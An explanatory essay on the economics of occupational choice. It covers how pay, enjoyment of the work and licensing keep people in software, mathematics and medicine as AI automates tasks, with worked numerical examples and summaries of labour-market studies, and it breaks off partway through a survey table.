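# Pay, Enjoyment and Licences: What Keeps People in Software, Mathematics and Medicine as AI Automates the Work

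## How pay, enjoyment and entry rules hold people in an occupation

Economists explain why people work in one occupation rather than another mainly by what it pays, how much they value the work apart from the pay, and how hard it is to enter the occupation or move to a different one. Artificial intelligence is changing all of these in the knowledge professions. It can lower pay by making a rare skill common, or raise pay by making each worker more productive. It can take over the tasks a person dreads or the ones that drew them to the job. It also affects whether long training looks worthwhile to people who have not started it.

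Software engineers are well paid and don't need an occupational licence, the legal permission that some jobs require. Research mathematics has few posts, and people compete for them largely because they want to do mathematics. Medicine also pays well, but doctors need a licence that takes years to get. Licensing can raise doctors' pay by limiting the number of competitors.

As of December 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long series of steps on their own) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *How much of your job will AI take over?* (McKay, 2026) describes how radiologists use AI to sharpen images, find abnormalities and predict disease, while they still talk to patients and write reports.

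### The choice to stay

A person stays in an occupation as long as

pay + nonmonetary value ≥ value of the outside option.

Nonmonetary value is everything a job gives besides pay: interest, status, colleagues, hours, danger. It equals the pay a person would give up for it, and is negative for someone who would pay to be rid of the work. The outside option is the person's best alternative, counting both pay and enjoyment. Böhm and von Gaudecker (2021), in *The Performance of Recent Methods for Estimating Skill Prices in Panel Data*, similarly write a worker's utility as a wage plus an "amenity value". They point out that researchers can infer from choices and wages only how much better or worse one occupation is than another, not how much a person likes the work in absolute terms.

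Suppose Ana and Chen are colleagues in a job that pays 100. Ana values the daily work itself at −5 and has an alternative worth 90. Chen values the same work at +30 and has an alternative that pays less but is enjoyable, worth 100 in total. Both stay at first. Now suppose that either pay falls to 80, or pay stays at 100 but AI takes over the enjoyable part of the work, so that both value what is left at −5.

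| Situation | Person | Pay | Nonmonetary value | Total | Outside option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Ana | 100 | −5 | 95 | 90 | stays |
| At the start | Chen | 100 | +30 | 130 | 100 | stays |
| Pay falls | Ana | 80 | −5 | 75 | 90 | leaves |
| Pay falls | Chen | 80 | +30 | 110 | 100 | stays |
| Enjoyable part goes | Ana | 100 | −5 | 95 | 90 | stays |
| Enjoyable part goes | Chen | 100 | −5 | 95 | 100 | leaves |

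The two shocks cause different people to leave. At the start, Chen is 30 better off than in the alternative and Ana only 5, so Chen would stay through a larger pay cut. But Chen's advantage comes entirely from enjoying the work, and a change that leaves Ana no worse off eliminates it.

In *Of Wages and Profit in the Different Employments of Labour and Stock*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that people would crowd into a plainly better job until its advantages fell to the common level, and would leave a plainly worse one until its advantages rose to that level. Differences in pay would then make up for differences in how pleasant the jobs are. Economists call these pay differences compensating differentials.

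Smith's levelling works through the people who are close to moving. A *marginal* worker values their job exactly as much as the best alternative, so even a slight worsening would make them leave. An *inframarginal* worker values their job more than the alternative. *The Changing Value of Employment* (Alonzo and Gallipoli, 2025) measures this gap as the loss of earnings that would leave a worker indifferent between their present occupation and their second choice. It estimates the gap from US census data on people aged 25 to 54, using pay, hours and the number of people in each occupation. On this estimate, most graduates would stay in their occupation even after a large loss of earnings. For 2018, the estimated average gap was $27,451 a year for men with a college degree and $18,861 for women with one, in 2000 dollars.

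In the same model, the number of people in an occupation rises by a little under 0.6 percent when its wage rises by 1 percent, and by 1.3 to 1.6 percent when its nonwage value rises by 1 percent. These figures are only weak evidence about whether making a job less enjoyable would drive out more people than cutting its pay, because 1 percent of nonwage value and 1 percent of pay are different amounts of money. Nonwage value in the model also includes prospects for promotion and later pay, so it is broader than enjoyment. The study divides the whole economy into thirteen occupations, with a single category for professional specialties, so it has no separate estimates for programmers and surgeons.

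Changing occupation can mean a new employer, perhaps a new city, and months of learning. Böhm and von Gaudecker add a fixed switching cost to their model, so a worker moves only if the gain exceeds that cost. With a switching cost of 10, Ana still leaves after the pay cut, because she gains 15. Chen no longer leaves when the enjoyable part of the work disappears, because the gain is only 5. Chen's job is now worse than the alternative, but anyone who looks only at resignations will miss the change.

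People can also be wrong about their alternatives. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues compared what German workers believed they could earn at other employers with objective benchmarks. Workers whose pay would change by 10 percent if they moved expected a change of only 1 percent. The study didn't cover moves to other occupations, about which people presumably know even less.

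AI can lower the value of a worker's alternatives as well as their present job. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, project individual workers' wages after language models have automated some of their tasks. For those who lose pay but do not move, potential pay also falls in the occupations they would most likely move to. Freund and Mann call these workers "trapped". Consistent with this, the survey in *What is Work For?* (2026) finds that people who see a higher risk of AI replacing their job ask for a lower minimum wage. This is a correlation, and a gloomy temperament could explain both answers, but it is still a reason not to treat Ana's 90 and Chen's 100 as fixed.

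### The choice to enter

Someone not yet in the occupation instead compares a whole career in it, including the fees and lost pay during training, with the best career available without that training. In *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*, the first part of the same chapter, Smith compared an educated worker to an expensive machine. He argued that the work must earn back the cost of the education, with a normal profit, within a lifetime of uncertain length.

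Suppose, ignoring interest, that training for Ana's job costs 300 in fees and lost pay and that a career lasts thirty years. A school-leaver with Ana's tastes and alternatives would gain 5 a year, or 150 over the career, and would not start because that is less than the 300. One with Chen's tastes would gain 30 a year, or 900, and would start. Ana has already trained, and the 300 is a sunk cost that she can't recover by leaving, so she compares only the 95 and the 90, and stays. An occupation can therefore keep members for years even though they would not choose it again.

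A newcomer's calculation also has to include the odds of success. Smith put the odds against a law student ever making a living from the law at twenty to one or worse. He thought that in a fair lottery, the one who succeeds would have to earn enough to make up for all those who fail. He observed that the law did not pay that much, yet people crowded into it anyway, partly for the reputation and partly because the young overrate their luck. The same argument applies to any field with many students and few posts.

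Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, modelled firms facing a price that moves at random. A firm outside the market has reason to wait, since the price may fall just after it pays to enter. Once in, it has reason to stay through a fall, since the price may recover and re-entering would cost money again. Uncertainty therefore widens the gap between the price at which firms enter and the much lower price at which they leave, and between the two they stay where they are. Dixit found the gap to be significant even when sunk costs are small. The model describes firms, but similar reasoning may apply to workers, since a medical degree is a large sunk cost and the future of most knowledge work is very uncertain.

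If this is right, AI should first reduce the number of people entering an occupation. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) tests this directly among workers under 30 in the occupations more exposed to AI. The number entering fell by 0.48 a month per 100 young workers, and the number leaving fell by 0.21, so young workers already in these occupations were no more likely to leave than before. But the margin of error is about as large as the estimated fall in entry and more than twice the estimated fall in exits. The fall in entry is clear only for young workers without a degree, at 1.45 per 100, and they are not the people who become mathematicians or doctors.

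### Who sorts into which occupation

The people in an occupation are never a random sample, because they chose it. The standard account of this is the Roy model, after the economist A. D. Roy, who in 1951 asked who in a community would hunt and who would fish. Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, sets it out in modern form. Each person has two skills and can sell only one of them. The logarithm of a person's wage in sector *j* is μⱼ + εⱼ, where μⱼ is the general pay level in that sector and εⱼ is how good this person is at its work. Someone who wants the higher income chooses sector 1 over sector 0 when

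ε₁ − ε₀ > μ₀ − μ₁.

The left side contains only the difference between the two skills, so the choice of occupation depends on comparative advantage (being better at one thing than at the other), not absolute advantage (being better than other people). The best fisherman in the village will hunt if he can earn 150 by hunting and only 120 by fishing.

When people choose between two occupations, such as hunting and fishing, whether each gets people who are above average at it depends on how widely each skill varies and how closely the two skills are related. When they are only loosely related, hunters are better than average at hunting and fishermen at fishing. When they are closely related and hunting skill varies much more, the most able people all hunt, because that is where ability pays most, and those left to fish are below average even at fishing. If fishing skill varies much more instead,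 the hunters are below average at hunting. As long as people choose the higher income, both groups cannot be below average at their own work.

A pay cut can raise or lower the average skill of those who remain in an occupation, depending on who chose it in the first place. If the occupation attracted people who are good at it, the first to leave are on average weaker than those who stay. If it attracted people who are below average at it, the better ones leave first. Comparing average pay in two occupations does not show which case applies, because those averages already reflect who chose each occupation.

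Autor assumes that people maximise income, and says this is only for simplicity. If people also value things other than pay, they sort into occupations by taste as well as by skill. Ana and Chen may be equally good at their job but differ in what else they could do and how much they like the work. The vocation argument, which claims that lower pay leaves an occupation with more devoted people, depends on this kind of sorting.

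### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is a single piece of work, such as reading a scan, testing a function or checking a lemma. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does for pay. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes how the boundaries of a job depend on a trade-off between specialisation, which favours narrow jobs, and the effort of coordinating many specialists, which favours broad ones.

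When a machine takes over one of the tasks in a job, workers spend the freed time on the others. Freund and Mann illustrate this with a job that spends 20 percent of its time on the automated task and 40, 10 and 30 percent on three others. After automation, those three take up 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent. Apart from any change in the occupation's general pay level, a worker's pay changes by the share of time the automated task took up, multiplied by how much better the worker is at the remaining tasks than at the lost one. In this example, someone who is 10 percent better at the automated task than at the rest loses about 2 percent of their pay, and someone who is 10 percent worse at it gains about 2 percent. According to McKay, people in the model whose strength was the automated task then tend to leave the occupation, and people whom that task had kept out enter it.

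This model represents skill carefully, but it treats a worker's liking for an occupation as a random draw unrelated to the occupation's tasks. Its projections therefore cannot account for a departure like Chen's, which happens because one particular task has gone.

AI *assists* with a task when the person still does it, but faster or better with the tool's help. It *automates* a task when the system does it and the person at most checks the result. The distinction is harder to see across a whole job. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), AI carries out several steps in a row and the worker needs only the skill to verify the final result. Every step in the chain is automated, but this looks like assistance at the level of the job because the worker is still employed and gets more done. Mann told McKay that he now spends much less time writing code and more time checking it, which is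 an improvement for him only if he prefers checking.

*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the existing measures and found that they leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast people adopt AI. The results of the employment studies in the review differ accordingly. US companies that adopted AI reduced hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13 percent, while in Denmark the economic effects were below 1 percent.

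Freund and Mann find that, in wages, workers on average benefit from moderate exposure and lose from high exposure, with wide differences within the same occupation, so losses are not proportional to exposure. Enjoyment depends less on the share of tasks exposed than on which tasks they are. Chen has one more reason to stay if AI does the paperwork, but may leave while the pay is still good if it does the proof or the program.

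## Pay and the supply of new professionals

An eighteen-year-old choosing a profession has to guess what it will pay until retirement. Economists value a career by adding up the expected pay for each year, counting later years for less because money that arrives earlier can earn interest. At 5 percent interest, thirty years of pay at 100 a year are worth about 1,540 at the start of work. If AI lowers pay by a fifth from the first year, this value also falls by a fifth. If the cut comes after ten years, the value falls by about 10 percent. Someone who will start work soon therefore has most reason to think about the next decade. Someone who must first train for ten years will earn all their professional pay in years that are much harder to predict.

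In *College Majors and Earnings Growth*, Choi, Kinsler and colleagues (2025) followed the same American workers over many years. The earnings of graduates in engineering, computer science and business grew at least as fast as those of graduates in education, the humanities and the social sciences. Starting salaries are the easiest figures for students to find, and students who picked a technical field because of them did not, on average, have slower earnings growth later. But nearly all of these careers took place before generative AI.

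### How closely students follow pay

Students move towards better-paid fields, with a delay. Long, Goldhaber and Huntington-Klein (2015), in *Do completed college majors respond to changes in wages?*, compared changes in pay with the majors American students completed between 1982 and 2012. Their choices most closely followed pay three years before graduation, when they were in their first year of college.

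*Skills, Majors, and Jobs* measures demand for each major at each college, using online job adverts in the places where its alumni live. When demand rises by 10 percent, the number of degrees rises by about 13 percent, and the response tends to grow with time. Colleges account for part of the response by assigning more teachers without permanent posts to the growing subjects. *Investment over the Business Cycle* (2015) finds that Americans who faced high unemployment at the usual age for college chose majors with higher wages and better chances of a job.

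Studies of students' beliefs find a smaller role for pay. Wiswall and Zafar gave students information about graduates' earnings and recorded how their beliefs and intended majors changed. Expected earnings and perceived ability both affected the choice of major, but differences in taste mattered most. Wiswall and Zafar also warn that people who like a subject often expect to earn more in it, so a study that ignores this link will attribute some of the effect of taste to pay. Pay may also be becoming less important. In *The Changing Importance of Earnings in College Major Choice*, Huntington-Klein and Ackert (2018) found that American graduates' choice of major depended less and less on earnings between 1973 and 2013.

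The number of students entering a field can respond strongly to pay even if most students ignore it. Suppose 5 students in every 100 choose engineering. If higher pay persuades one more to choose it, the number of engineering students rises by 20 percent, although the other 99 made the same choice they would have made anyway. The few undecided students are younger counterparts of the marginal workers described in the previous section.

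### Shortages and gluts

Students choose a profession years before they can work in it, so the supply of professionals lags behind demand. Kuehn and Salzman note that engineering has a long, fixed curriculum and that firms can't easily find substitutes for engineers' skills, so a rise in demand can push wages up sharply for a while. Richard Freeman modelled the effects of this lag in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976), using American data from 1948 to 1972.

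The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates Freeman's model with the founding of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumps, but for about four years there are no extra graduates, so wages rise and employers complain of a shortage. The high wages attract many students, but when they all graduate into the same market, wages fall and people talk of a glut. Enrolment then drops, and four years later engineers are scarce again. On a supply and demand graph, the path of wages and numbers looks like a cobweb.

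The same thing happens in reverse when demand falls. Suppose the wage is 150 minus the number of graduates, and the number of graduates is 0.8 times the wage when they enrolled. The wage settles at 83.3, with 66.7 graduates in each class. Demand then drops, and the wage becomes 130 minus the number of graduates. The table shows the next four classes, first if demand falls only once and then if it falls by another 20 with each new class.

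| Class | Graduates (one fall) | Wage (one fall) | Graduates (repeated falls) | Wage (repeated falls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 66.7 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| First after it | 66.7 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Second | 50.7 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 59.3 |
| Third | 63.5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| Fourth | 53.2 | 76.8 | 34.0 | 36.0 |

The first class enrolled when the wage was still 83.3, so it is as large as earlier classes but earns only 63.3. That low wage discourages new students, and the second class is small. Employers compete for its members and the wage rises to 79.3, which again attracts too many students. If demand falls only once, the wage moves towards a new resting point of 72.2, alternating above and below it, and each gap is 0.8 times the size of the one before. If students responded more strongly, with more than one extra graduate for each unit of wage, the swings would grow.

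After a single fall in demand, the people who enrol at the bottom of the slump earn more than any later class, which is the usual argument for entering an unpopular field. The argument fails if AI keeps lowering demand. With repeated falls, the second class is just as small, but it earns 59.3, less than the class before it, and wages keep falling. The small class adds 16 to the wage, so a second fall in demand of more than 16 cancels the rebound. Low enrolment leads to scarcity only if demand has roughly stopped falling, and enrolment figures can't show whether it has.

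Real markets should swing less than this example, in which the wage depends only on the newest class. Each real class adds only a small number of engineers to those already working. The National Academy of Engineering also says that since 1990 American employers have been able to bring in engineers on temporary visas within about a year, which makes the cycles shorter and the wage changes smaller.

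Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, replied that students look ahead. In their model, as the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes it, entry depends on the wages students expect over a career, the appeal of other professions and how many people entered a year earlier. Wages depend on the total number of engineers. A first-year student who sees full engineering schools therefore expects many competitors at graduation and is less likely to choose engineering. Ryoo and Rosen tested several assumptions about expectations, including one in which students look only at current wages. They concluded that students are at least partly forward-looking and that enrolment is "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects.

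If students had perfect foresight, the example would have no cobweb. The first class would still earn 63.3, because it enrolled before anyone knew of the fall. Later students would foresee a wage of 72.2, and just enough of them would enrol to produce it. Nobody would gain by choosing the unpopular field.

The historical evidence doesn't settle which model is better. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* extended Freeman's model to 1986 and found that it tracked American engineering enrolment accurately. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions* found support for Ryoo and Rosen's model among Canadian engineers and scientists. Both models can fit because, in ordinary years, current salaries predict future salaries fairly well. Their predictions differ when demand changes direction, but according to the National Academies chapter, these turning points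 appear in the data only years later.

The same chapter gives reasons to doubt that the forward-looking model fits people training for a doctorate. They must forecast pay seven or more years ahead, and may overestimate their chances of making a discovery or getting a permanent post. Research grants also create demand for doctoral students to staff projects, whether or not there will be jobs for them afterwards.

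Whether AI leads to shortages of professionals therefore depends on how well students predict demand. If they expect demand to keep falling and it recovers, the profession will be short of people until new professionals are trained. If they expect a recovery that doesn't come, the profession will have too many people.

### Which tasks disappear

Automation need not lower pay. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect depends on whether automation takes over an occupation's hard tasks or its easy ones. In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain, and a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can.

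When a machine takes the expert tasks, people who could not do them can now enter. The number of workers rises and pay falls. When it takes the easy tasks, everyone has to spend their time on the hard ones. Fewer people qualify, and those who do earn more. Two clerical jobs that computers transformed show both cases (pay is typical hourly pay after inflation):

| Occupation | Tasks removed | Pay, 1980 to 2018 | Workers, 1980 to 2018 |
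|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | mostly easy ones, such as basic bookkeeping | $13.07 to $18.17 (up 39%) | 1.62 to 1.11 million (down 32%) |
| Inventory clerks | mostly expert ones, such as tracking and pricing stock | $14.30 to $12.43 (down 13%) | 0.54 to 1.48 million (up 175%) |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations, measuring expertise from the words in official task descriptions so that the measure didn't rely on anyone's opinion of the work. A word counts as expert if it is rare and belongs mainly to one subject, as "elasticity" belongs to economics. They matched descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. When an occupation's expertise rose over a decade by a tenth of a standard deviation (a tenth of the typical gap between an occupation and the average), its pay rose by about 1.8 percent and its employment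 fell by about 5 percent, relative to other occupations. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations with 10 percent more tasks had 3.3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more workers.

These correlations could come from something other than automation. To test this, Autor and Thompson took each occupation's tasks in 1977 and calculated how its expertise would change if it lost all the routine ones, which computers were about to take over. Pay later fell in the occupations where they predicted a loss of expertise and rose where they predicted a gain, which makes a causal reading more believable. But changes in expertise account for only about 4 percent of the differences in pay growth that the other factors in the analysis leave unexplained. Autor and Thompson also can't tell how much of a fall in pay hits people already in the job and how much reflects weaker workers coming in.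 They accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason, because more productive clerks met all the demand for accounts.

Four occupations, including telephone operators, don't fit the pattern because employment in them collapsed. The model assumes that every occupation has some tasks left for people, so it is of little use for an occupation where machines can do nearly everything. This limitation matters more for AI than it did for the computers of the 1980s.

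*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies the same framework to AI. Basic coding is an easy task for a senior software engineer but an expert one for a junior developer, so automating it can help the senior engineer and hurt the junior. Some early evidence on pay comes from a study of job adverts in 39 countries, cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026). The study found that jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI offered slightly higher wages in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch.

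A rise in average pay may be less attractive to a student than it looks. Pay for accounting clerks rose partly because fewer people could do the job. Someone deciding whether to train should multiply the higher pay by the chance of meeting the higher standard, as with Smith's law students. If AI takes over the expert tasks instead, the student is more likely to meet the standard but would earn less.

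### Who gains and who loses within an occupation

Freund and Mann treat expertise as a mix of skills rather than a single scale, so in their model AI can affect colleagues in the same job differently. A lawyer whose strength is processing documents loses when AI takes over that task, while a colleague who is better with clients gains.

To estimate how skills vary, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 kinds of task and used a long-running survey of Americans' jobs and pay. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code. Economists both code and write, so their pay as an economist then indicates how well they write. Workers spend more than half their time on a single kind of task in only 2 percent of occupations, so automating one kind would leave at least half the work in almost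 every job.

In the model, moderate exposure raises pay on average and high exposure lowers it, because people tend to choose occupations whose main tasks they do well. If AI takes over a minor task, they spend more time on the work they do best, but they lose their advantage if it takes over the main task. The largest projected gains and losses both occur among people who stay in highly exposed occupations.

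Newcomers can also gain if automation takes over the task that had kept them out. Freund told McKay that his doctoral students are sometimes frustrated by how much mathematics they have to do. He thought the field would attract more people who are good at coming up with ideas if the tedious parts mattered less.

Freund and Mann project that, across the economy, analytical skill will earn less, while social skill and non-routine manual skill will earn more. They also project that low earners will gain somewhat more than high earners. This is discouraging for school-leavers whose main advantage is analysis, including many future programmers and mathematicians. But the projection's list of automated tasks comes from exposure ratings published in 2024, and AI has since become far more capable.

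AI will probably also create new specialities. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs that had not existed before 1970. Such jobs pay more than older jobs pay similar workers, especially when they arise from new technology, but the advantage shrinks as more people learn the skill. High pay in a new speciality is therefore a poor guide to what students will earn once they have trained for it.

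### What students have chosen since ChatGPT

In an October 2025 survey, Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* found that 42 percent of American bachelor's students had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI. Digital Watch's *Gallup finds AI is shaping some college students’ academic choices* puts the share who had done so at 13 percent of bachelor's students and 19 percent of those on shorter associate degrees. The question doesn't show whether they moved into or out of fields exposed to AI. A student might leave such a field out of fear or join one to learn to use the tools.

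Enrolment figures show no general move away from degrees that lead to AI-exposed jobs. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* sorted degrees by the AI exposure of the occupations their young graduates entered between 2009 and 2019. Enrolment in the most exposed fifth of degrees was 8 percent higher in 2025 than in 2017. Computer science enrolment had recently fallen, but growth in engineering and other exposed degrees more than made up for it.

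The 8 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because five of the eight years it covers came before ChatGPT. Between 2024 and 2025 alone, more exposed degrees tended to grow more slowly, but the margin of error just includes no relationship. Up to 2024, young people with exposed degrees were also about as likely as before to work in the usual occupations for their degree.

High pay is one reason to keep choosing exposed degrees. The Economic Innovation Group finds that graduates with the most exposed degrees earn the highest wages, and Steele and Cruz find that projections of exposure published since 2020 mostly rise with salary. Healthcare practice is the main exception, with high pay and relatively low exposure. Elsewhere, a student who wants to avoid AI usually has to accept lower pay today to protect against a loss that may not come. We can't tell from enrolment whether students have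 weighed this up, because those who follow only current salaries, as in Freeman's model, would choose the same courses as those who expect AI to make engineers more valuable.

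## Enjoyment of the work and what people give up for it

Many people accept lower pay for work they like. Two people who would give up the same amount of pay can like the work for different reasons, and AI may remove one person's reason but not the other's.

### What people enjoy about their work

Psychologists call a benefit intrinsic if it comes from the activity itself, and extrinsic if someone else gives it in return for the work, like pay or praise. In *What Makes Them Tick?*, Sauermann and Cohen (2008) divide intrinsic benefits into those that come from the effort of doing a task, such as enjoyment and intellectual challenge, and those that come from how it turns out, such as a feeling of achievement.

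This difference matters when a machine can produce the outcome without the effort. The craft motive is the wish to do the work oneself and do it well. The result motive is satisfaction from what the work achieves, whoever or whatever does it. Curiosity is the wish to find something out or understand it. People also want to be recognised by those whose opinion they respect, to be useful to others, and to have the company of colleagues. Usefulness is narrower than the result motive, since a mathematician can be delighted that a theorem is proved even if nobody ever needs it.

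Suppose Maya, a software engineer, spends a month with two colleagues writing a program that helps ambulances reach patients sooner. Apart from the pay, she values the month's work at 30. She then gets a button that instantly produces the same program and clearly explains how it works. The table shows what each motive is worth to her before she gets the button, after she gets it, and if it lets her finish two such projects in the month.

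| Motive | By hand | Button, one project | Button, two projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Result | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Recognition | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Usefulness to others | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Company of colleagues | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 29 |

The program is just as good as before, but Maya loses the craft value, and she also loses the recognition if everyone knows about the button. Her curiosity is satisfied only because the explanation lets her understand why the program works. The ambulances arrive just as soon, although she may feel less useful if anybody could have pressed the button.

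A second project brings Maya's total almost back to where it started. A colleague who valued craft at 20 and everything else as she does would see their total fall from 40 to 29, while the total for one who didn't care about craft at all would rise from 20 to 29. The same tool therefore makes the job better for one engineer and worse for another. Anyone who loves the craft can choose not to press the button at home, but an employer who wants programs will probably insist on it at work.

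Challenge also seems to affect how hard people work. Sauermann and Cohen studied more than 11,000 scientists and engineers in American companies. The desire for intellectual challenge was more strongly linked with both long hours and patent applications than any other motive they measured, including pay. This is a correlation, and people in challenging jobs may come to value challenge more. Patents are also a poor measure of achievement in software, where people in the sample averaged 0.23 applications in five years, compared with 2.53 in applied research.

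### Why simple wage comparisons mislead

If workers like some feature of a job, an employer who offers it can pay less. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, sets out a model by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein that shows how large this compensating differential should be. A university lets scientists choose their own approach to a problem and pays them *R*, just enough to keep them in science. A company can order them to take the most profitable approach. With probability α the scientist would have chosen that approach anyway, and otherwise having to follow it costs the scientist the equivalent of *z* in pay. The company must then offer

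*R* + (1 − α)*z*.

If *R* is 70, *z* is 20 and α is 0.6, the company has to pay 78. The extra 8 makes up for a loss of 20 that the scientist expects to suffer 40 percent of the time.

Measuring such a differential by comparing the pay of scientists who have a given freedom with the pay of those who don't can give the opposite of the right answer. Suppose every employer pays 15 less if it lets scientists publish their findings. An able scientist could earn 100 without publishing or 85 with the freedom to publish, and a less able one could earn 70 or 55. If the able scientist takes the 85 and the other takes the 70, anyone comparing them will conclude that the freedom to publish comes with 15 more in pay, although each of them would have to give up 15 to have it.

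Williams gives reasons to expect this pattern. The rewards of science go mostly to the best researchers, so they gain most from taking part, and because they can earn more, they can give up some pay for freedom. A second effect can hide the pay differential. Companies that let their scientists publish may hear about new discoveries sooner, and if they share the resulting profits with the scientists, pay rises.

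### What biologists give up to publish

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided the problem by comparing different job offers to the same person. Many scientists get several firm offers before they accept one, and differences between one person's offers can't come from differences in ability.

Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs and were open to leaving academia. The main sample was 66 people with 166 offers between them, at an average salary of a little over $60,000. When Stern compared salaries across all the offers, those that allowed publishing paid about 3 percent more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When he compared offers to the same scientist, those that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less, or roughly $15,000 a year at the average salary.

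The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on the fewer than twenty offers that did not allow publishing, while more than 90 percent did. The discount was smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern left out universities. But the study has other evidence of a discount. Employers who gave stronger incentives to publish also paid less, including outside universities. Stern also asked the scientists to rank their offers, and only 16 of 53 gave the best-paid offer the top rank for freedom to choose projects.

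A scientist might also accept low pay now because publications lead to better pay later, which would make the discount an investment and weak evidence of enjoyment. Stern took account of promotion prospects, bonuses and stock options, but the survey did not cover people's later careers. Publishing brings recognition and a place in a scientific community, whereas permission to continue one's own research is closer to craft and curiosity. Job offers with that permission also paid less, but this result weakened once Stern allowed for the type of employer. The study is therefore better evidence that scientists will accept lower pay for recognition than that they will accept it to do the work themselves.

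The discount that individuals accept can also differ greatly from the average. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their rules on publishing. The extra pay they wanted for giving up publishing varied widely. Many cared little about publishing, and some saw it as a burden. More able scientists wanted more because they had a stronger preference for publishing. Their reasons for publishing also mattered, even among scientists who cared about it equally. Sauermann and Roach suggest that someone who publishes to build a career may accept less now but ask for more later or leave, while someone who wants to advance science may accept the lower pay permanently.

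This variation explains why market wages can be a poor guide to how much people care about publishing. Suppose a hundred scientists are looking for work, and thirty of them don't mind giving up publishing. If companies that forbid it have only twenty jobs, they can fill them all without paying extra. The wage gap is then zero, even if the other seventy scientists would give up half their salary to publish. If the companies expand to fifty jobs, they have to hire some scientists who do mind, and pay more to attract them.

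Likewise, an employer who gives the interesting tasks to AI needn't raise pay as long as enough workers don't care about those tasks. But if more able workers tend to enjoy those tasks more, as Sauermann and Roach found for publishing, the employer will save on pay but lose some of the best people.

### What a new job is worth

Economists call the features of a job other than pay amenities. In *Firm Premia and Match Effects in Pay vs. Amenities* (2025), Humlum, Rasmussen and Rose measured the value of amenities by asking more than 20,000 workers in Denmark who had recently changed jobs for the lowest pay at which they would go back to their old job. A worker who moved from a job paying 100 to one paying 110, and would go back for 105, values the old job's amenities at 5 more than the new one's.

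The survey found about the same on average. Moving to a job with 10 percent higher pay came with a 5 percent loss in amenities. Only 0.7 points of that loss came from differences between companies that affect all their workers. The rest came from how well a particular job suited a particular person. A list of a company's benefits is therefore a poor guide to whether any one worker will enjoy the job.

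Chicago Booth Review's *Money Versus Perks* (2025) reports that workers at high-paying companies had more flexibility, better perks and less physical work, but also more stress, less job security and a weaker sense that their work benefited society. Ten percent more pay came with a 4 percent loss in amenities for women and a 7 percent loss for men. Workers in education rated their amenities highest, those in finance and health rated theirs lower, and those in hotels and restaurants rated theirs lowest. Hotel and restaurant jobs combine low pay with poor conditions, so not all differences in pay compensate for differences in conditions.

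Some of this trade-off arises because people rarely move to a job that is worse in every way, so those who accept a pay cut must usually be gaining something else. Humlum, Rasmussen and Rose accounted for this with a model of job search and still found that worse amenities cancel more than half of the wage advantage of high-paying companies.

Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Firm Pay, Amenities, and Inequality*. They asked workers to rank hypothetical offers from real companies, with wages set at random. How much workers valued a company's amenities was almost unrelated to how well it paid, so amenities did not offset differences in pay. The two studies have conflicting results on differences between companies, but this does not settle the larger part of the Danish result, which concerns the fit between a person and a job.

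### Who would refuse to stop working

The studies above measure how much more someone likes one job than another. In *What is Work For?*, Julian Jacobs of Oxford University and Google DeepMind compares having a job with not having one. With support from Google DeepMind, he surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. He asked workers how large a guaranteed income they would need to quit, in steps rising from 60 to 120 percent of their present salary.

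In Jacobs's model, the lowest acceptable guaranteed income is

pay + nonmonetary value of working − nonmonetary value of not working.

A person who earns 100 and would quit for 70 would give up 30 to be free of the job. A slight majority would quit for 80 percent of their salary or less, and about three quarters would quit for 100 percent, but one fifth refused even 120 percent. Raising the offer from 100 to 120 percent persuaded only about 5 percent more of the workers, so most of those who prefer to stay would need more than an extra 20 percent of their salary to quit.

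Jacobs also asked people how important different features of work were to them and sorted 6,224 respondents into four profiles by what they rated highest.

| Profile | Valued most | Share of workers | Refused 120% of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | purpose, learning, contributing to society | 33% | 23% |
| Transactional | pay and benefits | 26% | 14% |
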